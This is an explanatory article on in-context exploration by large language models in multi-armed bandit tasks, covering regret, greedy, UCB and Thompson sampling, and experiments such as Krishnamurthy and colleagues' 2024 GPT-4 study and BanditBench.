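# How well large language models explore and learn in context in bandit and sequential tasks

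## Bandit tasks and learning within an episode

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding software that carries out the actions it writes (a command, a click, a move in a game) and adds each result to the prompt, the text from which the model produces its next action. One continuous run is called an episode. The weights don't change during an episode, so what the agent learns can affect its later choices only through the prompt. Researchers have used small decision problems called multi-armed bandits to study how well language models use this record.

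Suppose a user asks a software agent to install twelve libraries on a server. The usual install command works for the first five but returns an error on the sixth, because someone has cut the server off from the site that hosts the libraries. The agent tries a different command, and a few steps later all twelve libraries are installed.

One explanation is a stored response. The training text may contain many transcripts in which a particular second command follows this error, and the agent writes that command as it would in any other job. Another is replanning toward a goal, in which the agent uses an earlier file listing that shows copies of the libraries on a local disk to work out a new route to the same end. The remaining explanation is within-episode learning, in which the agent tries a few alternatives without knowing what they will do, and the results shift its later choices toward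 the ones that work.

All of these explanations start from the same error message and end with the same finished job, so the recovery alone does not show which one is right. They differ in where the agent's knowledge of the remedy came from. Only within-episode learning requires the agent to have acquired it during the run, by trying untested options, reading the results, attributing each result to the right action and acting on what it concluded. Experimenters can measure these abilities in tasks much simpler than server maintenance. If a model lacks them there, the claim that it learned how to fix the server problem during the run needs much more evidence.

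### Supplied examples and earned rewards

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt to do a task better, with no change to its weights. It drew attention with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For example, a model given twenty input-output pairs of numbers and a twenty-first input can predict the missing output, much as a regression would. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) call this in-context supervised learning and distinguish it from in-context reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from the rewards its own actions bring.

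The two differ in more than the format of the prompt. A supplied example includes the right answer. A reward shows only how well one action did, not whether another would have done better. Somebody else also chose the twenty pairs of numbers, presumably with some care, whereas the agent's own record covers only what it happened to try. If it never tried the local disk, the prompt contains no result for the local disk, so the agent can't learn from the prompt how well it works.

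*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on the theory, classes learning from given data as passive and treats the bandit as the simplest step beyond it, because the learner's decisions determine which rewards it observes. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of online recommendation systems, which generate their own training data, so what they recommend today limits what they can learn from tomorrow.

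A model could be excellent at learning from supplied examples and still be poor at learning within an episode. Training aimed at the second skill can produce it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite several projects in which transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, learned to explore in context after being trained on records of reinforcement-learning agents or experts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set out to test whether a general-purpose language model explores without such training.

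### The bandit task

Bandit tasks are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay at different rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard version, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. Often the reward is either 1 or 0, in which case an arm's average reward is the probability that it gives a 1.

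Medical trials were the original motivation for studying bandit problems. A doctor who gives each patient the treatment with the best results so far serves that patient well on current evidence, but learns nothing about the alternatives. This is the conflict between exploitation, choosing what looks best now, and exploration, choosing an option for the information it will give.

Plain bandits are useful here because they mostly test exploration, together with the record-keeping needed to benefit from it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues list three capabilities that a decision-making agent needs: generalization, exploration and planning. A plain bandit requires hardly any planning in the usual sense, since a choice changes only what the learner knows about the arms, not the arms themselves. It also requires little generalization, because one arm's results carry no information about another's.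 A contextual bandit does require generalization, because each round comes with an input, such as the location of a visitor to a news site, and the best arm depends on that input.

In the basic bandit task, an arm's average reward never changes, so old evidence stays valid. The server case is different because the agent's install command worked five times and then stopped working. This is closer to what *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists as a non-stationary bandit, in which the reward distributions change over time and a long record of success can mislead the agent.

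Two quantities describe how hard a bandit is and how well a learner does on it. The gap of an arm is the difference between the best arm's average reward and its own. Regret is the sum of the gaps over all the choices made. If M is the best arm's average reward and m(t) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round t, then

R(T) = T × M − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)].

The formula uses the arms' true averages, so a lucky reward from a bad arm does not lower the regret. The main test problem of Krishnamurthy and colleagues has five arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and four that do so with probability 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so a learner that always picks a wrong arm has a regret of 20 over 100 rounds. A learner that picks among the five at random gathers plenty of information but never uses it, and its regret is still 0.16 per round on average, or 16 over 100 rounds.

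Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try other arms to find the best one. A good algorithm can make regret grow more and more slowly. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner is losing as much reward per round at the end as at the start.

### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

The greedy algorithm tries every arm once, then always picks the arm with the best average reward so far, so it never deliberately explores after those first tries.

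UCB, short for Upper Confidence Bound, scores each arm by its average plus a bonus, and picks the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(C / n).

Here n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm, and C sets the size of the bonus. An arm can score high because it has given high rewards or because the learner has rarely tried it. Slivkins uses C = 2 log T, which is large enough that an arm's true average almost certainly lies within one bonus of its observed average. When it does, the best arm's score is at least its true average, and the chosen arm's score is at least as high. But the chosen arm's score exceeds its own true average by at most two bonuses, so its gap is at most two bonuses. Since the bonus shrinks each time the arm is tried, the learner cannot keep picking an arm with a large gap. For a given set of arms, regret therefore grows only with the logarithm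 of T.

However, the guarantee is useful only for long runs. With a gap of 0.2 and 100 rounds, the same inequality allows up to about 920 tries of each bad arm, which is more than the total number of rounds. For their short experiments, Krishnamurthy and colleagues set C = 1, a rule of thumb that has worked well in practice.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses randomness to explore. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, a standard choice is to start by treating every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each result updates the distribution for the arm that produced it. In every round, the algorithm draws one value from each arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. The chance of picking an arm therefore equals the probability that it is the best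 arm, given the evidence so far.

An example from Russo and colleagues shows the difference. A learner has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with two successes. The last column below gives their figures for Thompson sampling, and the UCB scores come from the formula with C = 1.

| Action | Tries | Average reward | UCB score | Chance under Thompson sampling |
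|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 82% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | about 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 18% |

The greedy algorithm picks action 1 and will very likely keep picking it. UCB picks action 3 immediately. Thompson sampling mostly picks action 1 but picks action 3 in nearly one round in five. Actions 2 and 3 have the same average, but UCB and Thompson sampling treat them differently because action 2 has been tried a thousand times and is almost certainly not the best, while action 3 has been tried only five times and still could be. A cruder method that picks at random in a fixed share of rounds would test action 2 as often as action 3.

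### How greedy gets stuck

Return to the five arms, one paying with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.4, and let a greedy learner try each of them once. The best arm pays 0 with probability 0.4. The chance that none of the other four pays is 0.6^4, or about 0.13, so at least one of them pays 1 with probability 0.87. Both things happen together with probability

0.4 × (1 − 0.6^4) ≈ 0.35.

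In that 35% of runs, greedy never picks the best arm again. The best arm's average is 0 and can't change unless the arm is tried. Another arm that has succeeded once will always have a higher average, because one success in n tries gives an average of 1/n. The learner therefore keeps losing 0.2 per round, however many rounds it plays.

This textbook example, with numbers filled in, understates the problem. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated greedy 1,000 times on these five arms for 100 rounds, 48% of the runs never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds. Some of the difference between the example and the simulation comes from runs in which all five arms return 0 on their first pull. Greedy then keeps choosing the first arm to return a 1. If ties break at random, this is a wrong arm nearly three times in four, which adds about 4 percentage points. In other runs, the best arm starts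 with a 1 but then does badly. For example, if it returns 1, 0, 0, its average drops to a third, and greedy switches to a rival that also started with a 1. The rival's average then settles near 0.4, and greedy returns to the best arm only if that average falls below a third.

Greedy can still fail when it tries each arm several times at the start. With ten opening tries per arm, the chance that the best arm returns only zeros falls to about one in ten thousand, but greedy can abandon that arm even if some of the tries succeed. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that greedy fails far more generally. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues state the result, the probability of failure shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of opening tries per arm, so a hundred times as many tries may reduce it only tenfold.

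Greedy can also settle on a worse arm without having had bad luck with the best one. Russo and colleagues describe a version that starts by assuming an average reward of 0.5 for every arm and does not have to try them all. If the true averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it may happen to try the worst arm first and collect two rewards. Its estimate for that arm is then above the 0.5 it still assumes for the others, so it keeps choosing the worst arm.

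UCB gets out of the 35% trap quickly. Suppose that only one rival returned a reward in the opening round. With C = 1, the best arm and the three other arms that returned 0 each score 0 + 1 = 1, and the rival scores 1 + 1 = 2. If the rival then returns 0 twice, its score falls to 1.21 and then to 0.91, so UCB next chooses one of the four arms it has tried only once. Under Thompson sampling, a single 0 makes a low average more likely but doesn't rule out a high one. If one arm has returned 0 on its only try and another has returned 1, the first still gets the higher draw one time in six.

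Both methods still sometimes failed. In the same simulations, UCB never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds in 2% of runs, and the same happened with Thompson sampling in 1%. There is a theoretical reason to expect some failures from UCB. Banihashem and colleagues showed that a bonus of fixed size makes permanent failure rarer, but that eliminating it requires a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Looking a few choices ahead doesn't rule out failure either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a chain of users who share one record of results. Each user makes a few choices in a row, called an episode, and explores only as far as it improves those choices. For any fixed episode length, the chain still has a positive probability of abandoning the better arm.

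Still, greedy is sometimes the right policy. It does well when rewards carry little noise, when very many arms are nearly as good as the best one, and in some contextual bandits whose inputs vary so much that a greedy learner ends up testing different arms anyway. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compared greedy with UCB across different numbers of arms and rounds, and found a middle range of problems in which greedy had lower regret, although UCB did better over long runs. Exploring uses up rounds, and the information gained helps only if enough rounds remain to use it. An agent with three libraries left to install may do best to stick with the first workaround that succeeds. Over hundreds of similar choices, the same habit can lead to large losses, and language models have often shown it in bandit tests.

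## Why models settle on one option too early

An early bandit test of a language model allowed only ten choices per task, too few to show whether the model would have stayed with a bad option. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) told text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, that it was visiting casinos with two slot machines each. The model made ten choices in each of up to five casinos, and the prompt listed every earlier result. In the first casino, its losses shrank over the first four choices and then levelled off, and it did worse than both the greedy and UCB algorithms. After four casinos, it matched greedy and came close to UCB.

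Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the GPT-3 model, unlike UCB, tended to avoid the machine it knew less about. It improved from casino to casino mainly by becoming greedier, picking the machine with the better results more consistently. Being greedy loses little reward in a ten-round game, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that games this short can't distinguish a greedy strategy from UCB. Their 2024 experiment used longer games, and much of the later work on exploration by language models builds on it.

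### The 2024 experiment

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. In each round, the model received a description of the task, including the number of rounds, and a record of its results so far. The model then chose an arm, and a program drew the reward and added it to the record.

The basic prompt describes a room with coloured buttons that give rewards at fixed but unknown rates. It lists the past choices and rewards, and the model must reply with only the name of a colour. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied this prompt in five ways that might each help the model.

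| Element | Basic version | Alternative | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Pressing buttons | Showing advertisements to website visitors | Companies use bandit algorithms for this, so the training text may discuss them |
| Framing | Neutral | A hint to explore | It may also bring bandit algorithms into play |
| History | Raw | Summarized as a count and an average per arm | The model may make arithmetic errors |
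| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm, from which a program draws | The model may know a good mix but sample from it badly |
| Reasoning | None | Chain of thought | It helps on many other tasks |

Five elements with two options each give 2^5 = 32 prompt designs. The hint is mild; in the full button prompt that Krishnamurthy and colleagues print, it essentially tells the model that it is a bandit algorithm. The advertisement version adds that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation.

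They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the word it rates most probable, so any exploration has to come from the model itself. At temperature 1 random word choice can also produce some exploration. Prompts that ask for probabilities already introduce randomness, so they ran these only at temperature 0. This gave 48 configurations, each combining a prompt design with a temperature. GPT-4 had 72 because it often skipped the written reasoning unless the prompt repeated the request at the end, which added another prompt option.

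The hard instance is the five-armed bandit described earlier (0.6 for the best arm, 0.4 for the others). The easy instance has four arms, one paying with probability 0.75 and three with probability 0.25. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs in each configuration. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, so it played only ten of its 72 configurations in the main test, with ten runs each, and three runs per configuration on the easy instance or with advertisements. Llama 2 played ten runs per configuration, on the hard instance only. A few GPT-4 configurations also played 200 rounds, and one played 500. The experiment took about 250,000 calls to the two OpenAI models.

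### Counting failures instead of rewards

Ten runs of 100 rounds are too few to compare learners by the rewards they collect. On the hard instance, always choosing the best arm earns 60 rewards on average, and always choosing a wrong one earns 40. The median was about 51 for UCB and 48 for greedy, but luck moves the total of a single run by about five either way. With ten runs per method, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2.2 from luck alone, so greedy could easily come out ahead.

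Short runs also make a learner that commits early look better than it is. Suppose a learner settles immediately on one arm, which happens to be the best arm in half of its runs. Over 100 rounds it earns 50 rewards on average, about as many as Thompson sampling, which uses many of those rounds to explore. Over 500 rounds Thompson sampling earns clearly more, because half of the other learner's runs continue to earn an average of 0.2 less per round than the best arm would.

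Krishnamurthy and colleagues tracked which arms the model chose as well as the rewards it earned. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the model never chooses the best arm from round t to the end, and the suffix-failure frequency is the share of runs in which this happens. They mostly report it for the second half of the run. A model in such a run, like a greedy learner stuck on a worse arm, is unlikely to recover if given more rounds.

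A model could avoid suffix failures by trying every arm equally often for the whole run. To detect this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues took the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averaged it over runs and multiplied it by the number of arms. A score of 1 means every arm got the same number of rounds, and a score of 0 means at least one arm got none in every run. A good learner's score falls during the run as it drops the bad arms. A score that stays high indicates a uniform-like failure, in which the model doesn't use what it has learned. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) later applied both statistics to a different kind of agent.

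### Two ways to get stuck

The longest test ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt for 500 rounds. In over 60% of the 20 runs, the model chose the best button only a few times and then never again. In most of the other runs, it found the best button quickly and kept choosing it.

The table shows GPT-4's results on the hard instance over 100 rounds. In a greedy round, the model chose an arm with the highest average reward so far. The reward column is rescaled so that 0 means always choosing a wrong arm and 1 means always choosing the best one.

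| Method or GPT-4 prompt | Suffix failures | Least-chosen score | Greedy rounds | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Basic | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% | 0.70 |
| Basic + chain of thought | 50% | 0.09 | 78% | 0.35 |
| Basic + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
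| Basic + hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% | 0.45 |
| Basic + probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| Hint, summary, chain of thought | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.68 |
| The same, temperature 1 | 20% | 0.19 | 88% | 0.28 |
| The same + probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 49% | 0.37 |
| Hint, summary, chain of thought requested twice | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

The basic prompt has a similar suffix-failure rate with and without a summary, but the column of greedy rounds suggests different causes. With the summary, GPT-4 chose the button with the highest average in 99% of rounds, so it was running the greedy algorithm almost exactly and got stuck in the same way. With the raw history, it chose the highest average in only 52% of rounds, yet it still pressed the same button for long stretches, often when another button had a higher average. A greedy learner reads its record correctly but explores too little, while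 GPT-4 with the basic prompt also seems to have had trouble reading its record. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found greediness in Google's Gemma 2 models too.

Asking for probabilities removed the suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures instead. The least-chosen button was still chosen in eight to ten of the 100 rounds, compared with five or six under Thompson sampling and three or four under UCB. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran the basic prompt with probabilities for 200 rounds, with and without a summary. In both cases, the least-chosen score did not fall over time, and the rewards were clearly lower than those of the standard algorithms. A model that gives every button a probability of at least 10% in every round keeps choosing bad buttons, even if it has identified the best one.

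With advertisements, the same request for probabilities had the opposite effect. In each of the two GPT-4 configurations that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried, the model had suffix failures in two of three runs, and in every run it never showed at least one of the advertisements. GPT-3.5 had the same scores in all eight advertisement configurations that asked for probabilities, including suffix failures in 70% of runs, as would happen if it favoured the same advertisement in every round, whatever the results. The effect of a change to the prompt evidently depends on the rest of the prompt, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not say which individual changes help.

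The other two models did worse than GPT-4. Llama 2 had suffix failures in at least half of its runs in every configuration. GPT-3.5 did not succeed in any of its 48 configurations. With the hint, the summary and chain of thought at temperature 0, it chose greedily in every round and had suffix failures in 17 of 20 runs.

### The prompt that worked

Only the configuration in the last row of the table avoided both kinds of failure. It combines the hint, the summarized history and chain of thought at temperature 0, and repeats the request to think step by step at the end of the prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested it further in 40 runs of 200 rounds each, and did the same with a version that used the raw history instead of the summary.

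| Method | Suffix failures | Least-chosen score | Greedy rounds | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.12 | 81% | 0.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.23 | 66% | 0.59 |
| Greedy | 47% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, raw history | 12% | 0.11 | 75% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, summarized history | 3% | 0.29 | 68% | 0.54 |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues count the summarized version as a success and the raw version as a failure, even though the raw version has the higher median reward. These results are compatible, partly because the median stays the same however badly the worst few runs go. Greedy, the extreme case, had suffix failures in 47% of its runs, but its median reward was slightly higher than that of Thompson sampling.

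Exploration also gives up some reward in every run. With the summary, the model chose its least-used button in about 12 of the 200 rounds, compared with about four with the raw history. If the other wrong buttons follow the same pattern, the model with the summary would have spent nearly 30 more rounds on wrong buttons and lost almost six rewards as a result. The measured difference between the medians was 4.4 rewards.

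Over a longer run, the summarized version would catch up with the raw version if its exploration kept tapering off. The raw version got stuck about 10 percentage points more often. Averaged over all runs, this lowers its reward by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per round, the same as one extra try of a wrong button in every ten rounds. Up to round 200, the summarized version made about one extra try in every seven rounds, so it was still behind. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' plots show almost all of its runs moving slowly toward the best button, as Thompson sampling does, which suggests that its exploration would keep tapering off.

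The difference in suffix failures is also uncertain, because 3% of 40 runs is one run and 12% is five. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, six failures would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. The evidence that the raw version fails more often than UCB is much stronger, since a method with UCB's 2% failure rate would have well under a 1% chance of five or more failures in 40 runs.

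The often-repeated result that only one configuration succeeded is weak evidence about the others. With ten runs per configuration, five failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the failing prompts can't be ranked. The successful prompt had no failures in ten runs, while an otherwise identical prompt without the repeated request for reasoning had three. Chance could easily produce that difference, although the drop in greedy rounds from 93% to 69% suggests that the reminder did change GPT-4's behaviour. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no run that keeps the summary and the reminder but drops the hint, so their data can't show whether the hint mattered. They also don't report results for the successful prompt with advertisements or on the easy instance.

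The success itself is better established, because the prompt was retested after it was singled out and failed in only one of the 40 new runs. That puts its true rate of suffix failures over 200 rounds at no more than about 13%.

Other researchers later found another prompt that works. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) mainly studies tasks in which the agent also learns what reward its other options would have given, but a later version includes the hard instance over 100 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that both GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o succeeded on it with a prompt that asked for chain of thought and probabilities. The history in this prompt gave more weight to results from arms the agent was unlikely to choose. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues see this as consistent with their own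 result, because in both cases a program had processed the history before the model saw it. They report that the researchers who built BanditBench, a later set of bandit tests, similarly found that models failed to explore without substantial help.

An agent repairing a server usually has only a raw history of commands and error messages, so the raw version of the prompt is more relevant to it. With that version, GPT-4 was still choosing the best button at least some of the time in the second half of 35 of its 40 runs. It is therefore possible for a 2023 model to learn from a raw history which option works best. But a single successful run is weak evidence that it did so, because a model that commits early also settles on the best option in some of its runs.

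### Why the easy instance was easy

On the easy instance with buttons, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in any of the nine configurations Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried. Yet it explored little in five of them, where at least 97% of its choices were greedy.

Greedy is a good policy on this instance. The trap described earlier, in which the best arm fails on its first try and another arm succeeds, now has a probability of only

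0.25 × (1 − 0.75^3) ≈ 0.14,

against 0.35 on the hard instance. A wrong arm that succeeds on its first try also loses its lead sooner, because it pays only a quarter of the time. In simulations greedy still had suffix failures in 19% of runs, but its median reward was higher than that of UCB or Thompson sampling.

Three runs per configuration are very few, since a purely greedy learner would avoid suffix failures in all three more than half the time. But the seven configurations that asked for a single button had 21 runs in total, and if those runs were independent, a purely greedy learner would avoid suffix failures in all of them only about 1% of the time. So GPT-4 probably explored a little, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that very little exploration is enough here. They give the same explanation for another team's good result with GPT-4, in an experiment with only two arms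 and a gap of 0.6.

The advertisement scenario was harder, even with the easy instance. Three of the seven configurations that asked for a single advertisement had a suffix failure in one of their three runs. GPT-3.5 also had suffix failures in the buttons scenario, in up to 65% of runs.

Many practical repairs resemble the easy instance more than the hard one. An install command that fails because a site is unreachable will usually fail again, and a working alternative will usually keep working, so an agent can identify the fix after one or two tries. GPT-4's failures on the hard instance are not evidence that it couldn't do this. They matter more when results are noisy, for example when an overloaded server makes each command work only some of the time.

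### Looking for the cause in single decisions

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to determine whether the failing prompts made a model too greedy or too uniform. This is hard to see in a long run because each choice changes the history that the next choice depends on. They therefore gave GPT-3.5 prepared histories of 30 rounds and asked only for the next choice. They used 50 histories each from random choices, UCB and Thompson sampling, and counted how often the model chose the arm with the highest average reward and how often it chose the arm with the fewest tries.

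The results were fairly clear for two of the four prompts. With the summary added to the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 chose the arm with the highest average reward in 82% to 94% of cases, which looks too greedy. With the hint added instead, it chose that arm in about 20% of cases, the rate expected from picking among five arms at random, and it chose the least-tried arm in 38% to 60%.

GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 50% of its full runs with the basic prompt and in 80% with the basic prompt plus chain of thought. Yet Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged its single decisions with both prompts to be within the range of the standard algorithms. That range is very wide. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46% of the random histories, but in only 9% of the histories that UCB had produced. There was no fixed standard for calling a model too greedy, and they concluded that single decisions could not show whether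 it was.

The prepared histories also seldom put GPT-3.5 in the position of a stuck model, which has dozens of results for one arm and one or two for each of the others. Random choices, UCB and Thompson sampling rarely produce such a record. The share of greedy choices may not reveal a suffix failure either, because a suffix failure is a pattern over many rounds. Two learners can have the same share even if one uses its remaining choices to check neglected arms and the other uses them on arms it has already tested thoroughly.

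Harris and Slivkins (2025), who both worked on the original study, later got a clearer answer with a narrower test. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, they gave models raw histories in which each of five arms had the same number of results, and told them to pick the arm with the highest average, a task that requires no exploration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often picked the wrong arm, and they generally did worse when the history was longer or the top two averages were closer together. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2025, was right every time.

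Harris and Slivkins think these errors partly explain the 2024 failures with raw histories. The errors are consistent with the finding that GPT-4, given the basic prompt, did not choose the option with the highest average in nearly half of all rounds. But they don't explain why GPT-4 also got stuck when the prompt supplied the averages. In that case it chose the option with the highest average in 99% of rounds, but it didn't gather enough evidence about the others. GPT-5-mini's perfect score indicates that one cause of the earlier failures is gone, but the test did not measure whether the model explores.

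*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested newer models on a three-armed bandit, using an adapted version of the successful 2024 prompt, including its summarized history. When the arms had meaningless names and each arm always paid the same amount, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB, while OLMo-3.1-32B had two to three times as much. With constant rewards, however, a learner needs to try each arm only once and can then be greedy, whereas the hard instance also requires it to go back to an arm that has already paid poorly.

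## What changes when the history is summarized for the model

In the successful GPT-4 prompt of 2024, a program calculated how many times each button had been pressed and its average reward, then gave the model both figures. GPT-4's share of the success depends on how much that program contributed.

Suppose a model recommends one of three videos in each round and gets a reward of 1 if the user watches it. With a raw history, the model has to find each video's results in a list that grows by one line per round, count them and compute their average. It must then judge how uncertain each average is, because an average of two results could easily change with the next one. Finally, it has to weigh the averages against their uncertainty to choose a video.

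With a summary, the model no longer has to search the history, count or average. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tested a further aid that also relieves it of most of the judgement of uncertainty. A program computes UCB's average and bonus for every option, so the model only has to add them and compare the totals. Here is one history of eight rounds in all three formats, with the wording shortened.

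| Format | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Raw | A, reward 1; B, reward 0; C, reward 1; A, reward 1; A, reward 0; A, reward 1; C, reward 0; A, reward 0 |
| Summarized | A: 5 times, average 0.60; B: once, average 0; C: twice, average 0.50 |
| With UCB's terms | A: 5 times, value 0.60, bonus 0.45; B: once, value 0, bonus 1.00; C: twice, value 0.50, bonus 0.71 |

A greedy learner would choose A. UCB would choose C because its total is 1.21, compared with 1.05 for A and 1.00 for B. A model given the summary has to infer on its own that two tries are too few to rule C out. The bonuses in the table are √(1/n), as in the earlier examples. Nie and colleagues give the formula α√(log t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and α sets how much the learner explores.

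They call a text format sufficient if the best possible agent loses nothing in the long run by reading it instead of the raw history. In terms of the regret R(T) over T rounds, the condition is that

[lowest possible R(T)/T with the format] − [lowest possible R(T)/T with the raw history] → 0 as T grows.

Counts and averages meet this condition in a plain bandit because the arms never change, so the order of the results carries no information. UCB's terms also meet it, because UCB chooses using only those terms and its regret per round goes to zero. The raw history already contains enough information for an ideal reader, so if a model does better with one of these formats than with another, the better format probably supplies something the model can't work out for itself.

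The condition is weak, since a format that left out the first hundred rounds would also be sufficient because losing them makes no difference in the limit. Whether a format is sufficient also depends on the task. In the server example, a summary would list six tries of the usual install command with an average of 0.83, which makes the command look like a good choice, while the raw list shows that the only failure came last.

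### BanditBench and its win rate

Nie and colleagues compared the formats on BanditBench, a set of 16 bandit tasks and two contextual ones. The bandit tasks combine two kinds of reward (0 or 1, or a number with random noise), two levels of difficulty, two numbers of arms and two kinds of arm names (meaningless ones such as "Video AA", or descriptive names of clothes). In the harder tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, the best arm gives a 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, as in the hard instance from 2024.

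In the contextual tasks, the agent recommends one of 10 or 30 films to a new user in each of 200 rounds. The users come from the film-rating site MovieLens. The prompt gives each user's age, occupation and home county, along with five numbers representing the user's tastes. The rating is a weighted sum of these five numbers, with different weights for each film, and the agent must work out the weights from earlier ratings. With 30 films, it gets fewer than seven ratings per film on average. LinUCB, the version of UCB for such tasks, estimates the weights by regression and adds a bonus that is larger when a film has had few ratings from similar users.

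Each system ran 30 times on each task. Because rewards on different tasks are not comparable, systems were scored by win rate, the percentage of comparisons a system wins across all opponents and tasks. A system wins a comparison only if its total reward on a task is higher than its opponent's and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

A system's win rate therefore depends on its opponents, most of which were versions of the same few models with different prompts or training. For the bandit tasks, the published rates are consistent with 512 comparisons per system (32 opponents on 16 tasks). Fourteen of the systems were versions of Google's small Gemma models, so another system that beat all fourteen on every task but beat no other opponent would score 44%. The practical upper limit is UCB's 90.6%.

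### Which models the summary helped

All four language models date from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the largest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and two Gemma models with about 9 billion and 2 billion parameters.

| Win rate (%) | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Flash | Pro | Flash, contextual | Pro, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summarized history | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
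| UCB's terms | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| UCB or LinUCB itself | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

The summary helped Pro a good deal in the plain bandits. Adding UCB's terms didn't help further, since the difference between 60.0 and 59.6 is two comparisons out of 512. Nie and colleagues suggest that the terms are such simple functions of the count and the average that a model can compute them itself. That may be so, but Pro was still far behind UCB with either format, so it evidently wasn't using the terms as UCB does.

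They also write that the aids improved exploration in all models, but in their own figures the summary halved Gemma 9B's win rate, and UCB's terms lowered the rates of both Gemma models. The correct averages in a summary help only if the model acts on them. In the tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, Gemma 9B with a summary spread its choices more evenly as the run went on, when a good learner would have been dropping the bad arms.

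The aid made far more difference in the contextual tasks. With raw histories, Flash won no comparisons and Pro won two of 28. With LinUCB's terms, Pro won 18. The improvement is large mainly because the program took over a large calculation. A model reading the raw history would have had to fit a regression for every film, and it couldn't write out any of the work because the sample prompt told it to answer with only a film's name.

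### Whether the models improved during a run

For the tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, Nie and colleagues also report how often each system had chosen the best arm by a given round. This shows whether a model chose better as the run went on, which win rates don't.

| Best-arm choices so far (%) | Round 100 | Round 250 | Round 500 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 32.7 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 65.0 |
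| Pro, summarized | 15.1 | 19.1 | 21.8 | 23.5 |
| Pro, UCB's terms | 11.9 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| Flash, summarized | 9.3 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Flash, UCB's terms | 14.4 | 15.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 |

These are running totals, so early mistakes lower the later figures. In rounds 501 to 1,000 alone, UCB chose the best arm 71% of the time, Pro with a summary 25%, and Flash with a summary 11%. Pro learned something, having started at 15%, but nearly all of its improvement came in the first 250 rounds.

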